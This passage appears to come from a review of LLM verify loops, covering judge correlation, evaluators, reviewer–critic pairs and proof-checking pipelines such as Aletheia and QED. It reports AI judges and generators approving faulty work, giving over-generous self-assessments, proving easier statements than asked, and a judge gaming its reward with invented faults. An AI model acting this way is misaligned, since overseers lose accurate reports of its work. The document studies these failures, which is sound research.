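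Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify on current research, with stronger models in both roles. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held once the mistakes were corrected. A verify loop that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have sent back 11 papers whose main results were right. That might be good, since the papers needed correcting, but only if the reviser could fix each mistake without damaging the rest of the paper. The account doesn't include the number of false reports.

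OSVerify also helped an agent that solves mathematical problems prove three open conjectures in the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other areas of mathematics. OSVerify judged attempts during the search and passed the final proofs, which experts then confirmed. In a separate paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 50 years, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. These cases show that the method can find errors in difficult new work, but measuring its contribution to the three proofs would require running the same agent without it.

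### How much a second judge adds

The any-reject rule and majority voting both benefit from judges that make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

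Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this agreement, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same error. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task where people had supplied the reference ratings.

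Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this overlap as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority opinion of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above 2.6 votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most similar judges, although they come from different companies.

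The nine-model majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but an owner would need labelled examples to know in advance which judge was best. Some of the shared errors may come from judges reading ambiguous sentences the same way. But when Kohli looked only at items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth just 2.7 votes.

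The effective number of votes describes majority voting better than it describes a veto. The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, while all nine judges were wrong on 51. The judges were unanimous on only 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Unanimity was therefore informative, but far from the near certainty that nine independent judges would give.

Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers several times and measured the correlation between each judge's errors. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for four sizes of Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The paper's example, Qwen3-1.7B, illustrates the effect poorly. Its accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2%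 with five, but because it was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Better evidence is that predictions assuming independence missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for predictions that used the measured correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than independent votes would have.

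Under majority voting, good evidence found by one judge may also fail to change the verdict. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that, on a panel with an odd number of judges, replacing one judge's vote can change the majority verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote. Suppose four of five judges accept a program, then one of the four runs a test that the program fails and changes its vote to reject. The program still passes, three to two. Under an any-reject rule, that one vote would be enough to reject the program even if all the other judges had accepted it.

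### When every judge must approve

With several judges, an any-reject rule requires unanimous approval, which makes missing verdicts dangerous. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searches for proofs about how much of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost, an open problem in coding theory. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each finished attempt, and all three had to approve it.

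Twelve attempts reached the three judges. In ten cases, the Claude judge returned an error or an unreadable response, which the system recorded as a rejection. None of those ten could have passed, even with a perfect proof. The runs ended normally, so the operators saw no sign of a problem until they examined the logs. As with the unreadable verdicts in the study by Jain and colleagues, the loop should have rerun the judge.

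In three of the 12 cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected. Each attempt was presented as a solution to the problem, so a system with Gemini as its only judge would have announced a solution in all three cases. Xu and colleagues credit the second model with preventing this. That is plausible, but no expert checked the three proofs, and Gemini might also have rejected them if asked again.

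The system also kept useful statements for later attempts. Of 93 stored statements, 24 came from the judges' arguments against rejected proofs. One was a corrected calculation, "*p* = 4/9, not 5/8", which made sense only as an objection to a particular proof. A loop that saves criticism for later rounds should also save what the criticism was about.

### A critic for the reviewer

Error validation can also be a conversation. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a critic to a loop for writing code. A reviewer examines the program, and the critic then checks the review for unfounded complaints and missed faults. The two discuss the review for up to five rounds without changing the program. Once they agree, the main agent edits the program and the process starts again. The loop stops when the first review of a version finds no faults and the critic agrees.

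The table shows results on 105 competitive-programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. MARS uses three independent reviewers and a fourth model that combines their reports.

| Method | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| Self-refinement | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 |

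Qiu and Gill attribute the improvement to the interaction between reviewer and critic. But the main agent could edit the code repeatedly in the reviewer–critic version, and edited it only once in the versions with one or two reviewers. The right comparison would have been a single reviewer with the same number of rounds.

At first, the critic did not help with code review. Qiu and Gill compared each method's comments on 100 real code changes with those of the human reviewers. The reviewer–critic pair had the lowest F1 score, 0.457, while the other methods scored about 0.50. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. In another, the critic endorsed the reviewer's doubtful complaints and added one of its own. Qiu and Gill call this "false consensus".

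To fix this, they changed what counts as disagreement. The critic must now mark whether it is citing code that contradicts a complaint or only raising a concern. If it only raises a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the complaint, and drop the complaint if the code refutes it. F1 rose to 0.533, the best of the group. Since they wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, the gain might be smaller on new code. The human comments are also an imperfect standard, because a real bug that the human reviewer missed counts as a false report.

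On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, the reviewer–critic loop solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without review. It solved 18 more issues but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one success, the reviewer overlooked the cause of a plotting bug and the critic caught it, which led to a shorter patch than the other methods produced. In one failure, the issue asked for a new option when writing a table. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user read the table separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent then added code for reading tables, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed the tests. The reviewer's question was reasonable, so checking whether the fault was real would not have prevented the failure, and the critic also needed to check whether the request covered it.

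When Yang and colleagues had a weak judge debate a stronger one, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points from the first round to the last. Some of that gain could come from later verdicts being easier to read, because their program counted an unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for answer A. The program didn't record how often this happened.

### Making the author defend an answer

A loop can also require the author to answer objections before the judge decides. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a "prover" answers a question and supports the answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. A "verifier" accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover can defend the claim or change its answer. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed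 it. Other answers can go to a stronger model or a person.

The main test used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system reported 77% of its answers, and 84.2% of those were right. When a stricter prompt required the verifier to make at least one challenge before accepting, the system reported 65% of its answers, and 89.9% of those were right.

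The published figures also give the two error rates. In this table, *f* is the share of wrong answers that the system reported with high confidence, and *r* is the share of right answers that it withheld.

| Prover | Verifier | Answers right | *f* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.8% | 52% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, must challenge | 79.8% | 33% | 27% |
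| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8% | 5% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 27% | 42% |

The compulsory challenge mostly made Haiku stricter. It cut *f* by 20 points and raised *r* by 11, while *d*′ rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1. The last row shows what can happen when a weak verifier can veto a strong author's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 11 questions wrong, and Flash-Lite's verdicts withheld eight of those answers along with 78 right ones. That may be acceptable if a person reads the withheld answers, but in a loop that revises them automatically, nearly all the revisions would start from a right answer.

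A simpler method did about as well as the compulsory challenge. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each question eight times and reported the answer only if all eight agreed. This gave answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. It needed eight calls per question, while the challenge needed about six. The two methods made partly different mistakes. On the 107 questions where both were confident, 96.3% of the answers were right.

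On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are much harder, Haiku's verdicts on Sonnet's answers became misleading. The answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could challenge only claims it knew something about and accepted those it couldn't assess. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31% of the rest.

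## Reports from systems in use

Developers who run verify loops on real work usually combine several settings that experiments test one at a time. Their reports cover longer and harder tasks than most experiments do, and describe failures that a benchmark wouldn't record. But developers seldom repeat a task with only one setting changed, and they often rewrite prompts or overrule the judge during a run, so their reports are better evidence of how a loop can fail than of which setting made it succeed.

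### Making an evaluator strict enough

Anthropic's March 2026 account describes three agents running on Claude Opus 4.5. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator built the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested each feature before the generator moved on.

The engineer separated the evaluator from the generator because agents that judged their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. Separating the two didn't solve the problem, because the new evaluator was still generous. Both agents were Claude, so we can't tell from the account whether the cause was self-preference or general leniency.

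In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but rationalized them as minor and approved the work. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk about the same experiments, adds that early evaluators put off bugs instead of requiring a fix. Some of Ghafouri's clinical judges made the same mistake. The evaluator also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

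To correct this, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote the prompt to prevent them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. The account gives no error rates from before or after, so the tuning may have made the evaluator more accurate or only more likely to reject work. The engineer reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work, which supports giving the adversarial instruction to a separate judge.

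The separate threshold for each criterion made it harder for the evaluator to pass work despite a fault. The evaluator could still do so by giving a higher score, so how well the thresholds worked depended on its tuning.

The evaluator also used the running application, clicking through its pages with a browser-control tool called Playwright. Before the generator wrote any code, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for the level editor of a game maker. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the evaluator found a bug in that project's web server that the automated tests had missed. Even after tuning, the evaluator overlooked small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

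### What the loop added and what it cost

The engineer had the three-agent loop and a single agent each build the game maker from the same one-sentence request. The single agent's version looked plausible, but its characters didn't respond to the controls. The loop's version was playable, although the player got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The loop cost over 20 times as much, about $200 for a run of about six hours, according to Prabaker and Wilson.

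This comparison is based on one run of each, and the evaluator wasn't the only difference. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features, and the loop used far more compute. For about the same money, the engineer could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best game. The evaluator's logs are better evidence of its value, because they list specific faults that the generator had missed.

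In a separate test on web design, the loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds. The evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off, although the engineer often liked a middle version best. The designs also tended to become more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. Before any criticism, first drafts written with the grading criteria were already noticeably better than those written without them, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what good work looks like. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they put Self-Refine's full requirement in the first prompt.

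Criticism can also remove content the work needs. Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026), in *TriAdReview*, tested adversarial review on five kinds of technical writing, in a small experiment rather than a system in use. They told one reviewer to act as a "devil's advocate" and another as a "proposal destroyer". Average scores rose 10.1% at seven times the cost, but scores on requirements analysis fell 7.5% because the reviewers had the generator cut parts that the request called for.

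The 10.1% gain is based on scores from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also wrote the documents. Scores from a second model, one of the reviewers, showed a gain of only 2.7%, which could be chance. Each reviewer saw at most 3,000 characters of a proposal, which may explain some of the bad advice.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the separate stages and ran the evaluator only after the build. The evaluator still helped on harder tasks, but it was an unnecessary expense on those the new model handled reliably alone. When the loop built a music-production program for about $124, the evaluator reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the program worked but not that its music was good, and the people who listened thought the music was poor.

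This fits the formula in the second section, where a strict judge becomes less useful as more of the first drafts are valid. An adversarial default that was worth using with Opus 4.5 may not be worth using with a later model.

### Trying to disprove reported defects

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) applied the adversarial default to reports of suspected defects. Over 31 days, agents reported possible defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, and other agents tried to disprove them. Rejecting a report here means deciding that the alleged fault isn't real, so the process is a form of error validation.

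Each suspected defect first went to one agent that argued it was real and two that argued it wasn't. The two arguing against it were given the claim but not the reasoning behind it. One refutation based on the code was enough to reject the claim. Claims that weren't rejected went to five more agents, two for and three against, then to a practical test and finally to a model from another developer.

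The reviewers rejected about 135 of some 171 suspected defects, or 79%. Agarwal worked out these figures afterwards, from campaigns run while the rules were still changing. In two later campaigns under settled rules, the reviewers rejected 25 of 30. The project led to four officially registered vulnerabilities and several fixes that maintainers accepted, so at least some of the reports they didn't reject were correct.

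The rejection rate alone doesn't show how good the reviewers were. Suppose all 36 or so surviving reports described real defects. If none of the 135 rejected reports did, the reviewers rejected no real defects. If 20 of them did, the reviewers rejected 36% of the real defects. The rejection rate is 79% in both cases, and Agarwal didn't measure how many real defects the reviewers rejected. The rejection rate also depends on what the agents propose. In the text of the C++ standard, the process confirmed about 20 of 23 suspected defects, so it rejected only about 13%.

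Unanimous reviewers were wrong both in accepting findings and in rejecting them. In one campaign, which used more than 80 agents on an encryption library, ten dedicated reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, all endorsed a flaw that didn't exist. They all assumed something that holds in normal use but not under the attack they were considering. Another agent, starting with a fresh context, compiled the library, ran three test cases and disproved the claim. Agarwal writes elsewhere that all 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but the detailed account mentions only the ten.

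In another campaign, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real defect because they judged that only an implausibly large file could trigger it. The operator overruled them and had an agent search for a smaller trigger. The agent found one, and the defect became one of the four registered vulnerabilities.

In both cases the reviewers lacked a fact about how the software behaves, so a more adversarial instruction probably wouldn't have helped. After the first case, Agarwal required a practical test before any security report could leave the system. Tests can also mislead. One detected data that it had computed itself and reported that data as a leak from the library.

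Also in this campaign, a model from a second developer examined 19 proposed fixes that models from the first developer had approved, and found errors in three. If those findings were correct, at least 16% of the approved fixes were faulty. The second model also found three bugs that the first developer's models had missed. But it rarely changed the outcome for suspected defects, rejecting only about five that had survived the earlier stages.

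False reports waste the time of the people who have to read them. Agarwal notes that curl, an open-source project, closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, maintainers read more than 20 reports for each real fault. But a high share of confirmed reports doesn't make an automated reviewer safe to rely on, because a tool that reports only obvious faults can be right nearly every time and still accept most faulty code.

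One person with experience in the field ran the whole project, chose the targets and wrote new rules after each failure, including 56 in the campaign on the encryption library alone. Agarwal never removed any part of the process to measure its effect, so the results can't show whether the adversarial instructions, the hidden reasoning, the second developer's model or the operator contributed most.

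### Proofs that must pass every check

Some loops for mathematics accept a proof only if it passes several checks by the same model. Huang and Yang (2025) required five such checks in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

The judge must find faults without repairing them. It labels each fault as either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a gap in the justification. After a gap, it assumes the disputed step is true and checks the rest of the proof. An optional second check then removes mistaken complaints. The reviser can also disagree with a complaint, and the prompt then encourages it to explain the step more clearly instead of changing the argument.

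With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in every role, this loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In tests by MathArena, an independent evaluation group, the same models scored between 21% and 38% when they chose the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang, however, reran their loop an unspecified number of times.

MathArena later made a fairer comparison by running the published code on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% alone. The loop as a whole clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strict judge from that of extra attempts and computing.

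In Huang and Yang's experience, the judge seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags gaps that a mathematician wouldn't consider gaps. They didn't measure its error rates.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) raised the number of checks to 64. If the checks are independent and each has only a 5% chance of catching a certain faulty proof, the proof passes all 64 with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But if each check wrongly rejects valid proofs just 1% of the time, a valid proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. A loop can therefore use this many checks only if its judge almost never reports faults that aren't there.

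Shao and colleagues trained their judge to avoid inventing faults in proofs. They initially rewarded it for giving each proof the same score as human experts. The judge could then earn the full reward on a flawed proof by reporting an imaginary fault, as long as the score was right. So they trained a second judge to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and made the first judge's reward depend on the result. The average quality of the first judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the second judge supplied those quality ratings, and the first had been trained to earn high ratings from it.

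The generator also needed training to assess its own proofs. When prompted to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for accurate assessments as well as for good proofs.

The final system used one model as generator, judge and reviser. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and repeatedly revised the best ones, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. Self-refinement can work well after suitable training, but an owner can't get the same result just by changing the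 judge's prompt.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. A proof counted as correct if no check found a fault that survived validation. If every check missed the same fault, the system would train the judge to accept it. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figures.

### How many accepted proofs are right

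Most drafts on open research problems are wrong, so even a fairly strict judge can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a mathematics agent with a separate generator, judge and reviser, is a good example because its developers published its failures.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and listed as open. Aletheia returned answers to 212. Human graders could settle 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, so wrong answers outnumbered right ones by more than two to one. Leaving out the 12 ambiguous answers, Aletheia failed to solve 625 problems. It gave a wrong answer to 22% of them and no answer to the other 78%.

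Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid answers to a flawed or misread version of the question, and many of them were trivial. A judge that checks a proof against the literal problem statement would accept them.

The next table compares these results with other tests of Aletheia. The first two rows come from *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The tests used slightly different versions of Aletheia, so they differ in more than the difficulty of the problems.

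| Problems | Answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | fewer than 60% | over 82% |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% of those graded |
| FirstProof, first version | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, second version | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

FirstProof is a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research, released in February 2026. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Aletheia solved six. That count relies on the researchers' own expertise to choose the better of two versions for each problem. For one of the six, only five of seven experts considered the proof correct.

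They also added an adversarial check after Aletheia's own judge, instructing Gemini to search for errors and unstated assumptions. The check rejected one answer and led to repairs in two others, but one of the repaired answers was still critically flawed. In all, three of the 12 answers that passed both checks failed expert review. One of these was based on a misreading of the question, and another left out too much.

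Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to give no answer when it can't find one that passes verification. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in exchange for more reliable ones, because experts have little time to check solutions.

The QED system has a better record among the proofs it accepted. *QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) reports tests of the system on 18 research projects that mathematicians had proposed. The judge first compares the claim word by word with the original problem, because generators sometimes prove an easier statement. It also checks every citation against its source. Only a proof that passes these checks gets a line-by-line review. When GPT-5.5 was both generator and judge, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17.

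An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of zero, meaning that none of the accepted proofs was wrong. With only 17 accepted proofs, the long-run share of wrong ones could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). The uncertainty is greater if many of the 17 concern the same few problems, which is likely, since QED solved only five of the 18 projects. The paper doesn't say how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid, so the judge may have avoided false positives partly by rejecting valid proofs.

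An and colleagues say they moved to a more independent judge because models were too lenient towards their own proofs. But in the run with no known false acceptances, the generator and judge were the same model in separate sessions. That suggests the detailed checks mattered more than a change of model, although nobody ran the same projects with a different judge. The few tests that removed parts of the system covered only two problems. In one test, the generator no longer had to mark and fully explain the hardest steps, and it proved the easier half of each result but only sketched the harder half.

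Wrongly accepting a claim does more damage if the loop builds on that claim. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), the newer systems Danus and Ansatz keep a shared store of intermediate claims that a language model has approved. An error in one of those claims can spread to every later proof that uses it.

### Counting failures and checking proofs by machine

Reports like those on Aletheia's Erdős answers are unusual. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. Without those figures, readers can't tell from a list of solved problems how often a loop succeeds or what a success costs.

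*FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 open problems chosen in advance, allowed them $300 per problem, and counted only solutions that passed formal verification. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four systems solved none. The result applies only to that budget. A month earlier, before releasing Astra, OpenAI had published the model's solutions to ten open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that all ten came with certificates for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

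A proof checker removes the problem of a lenient judge because it accepts only proofs that establish the formal statement it is given. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős problems would have failed this second check, even with formal proofs.
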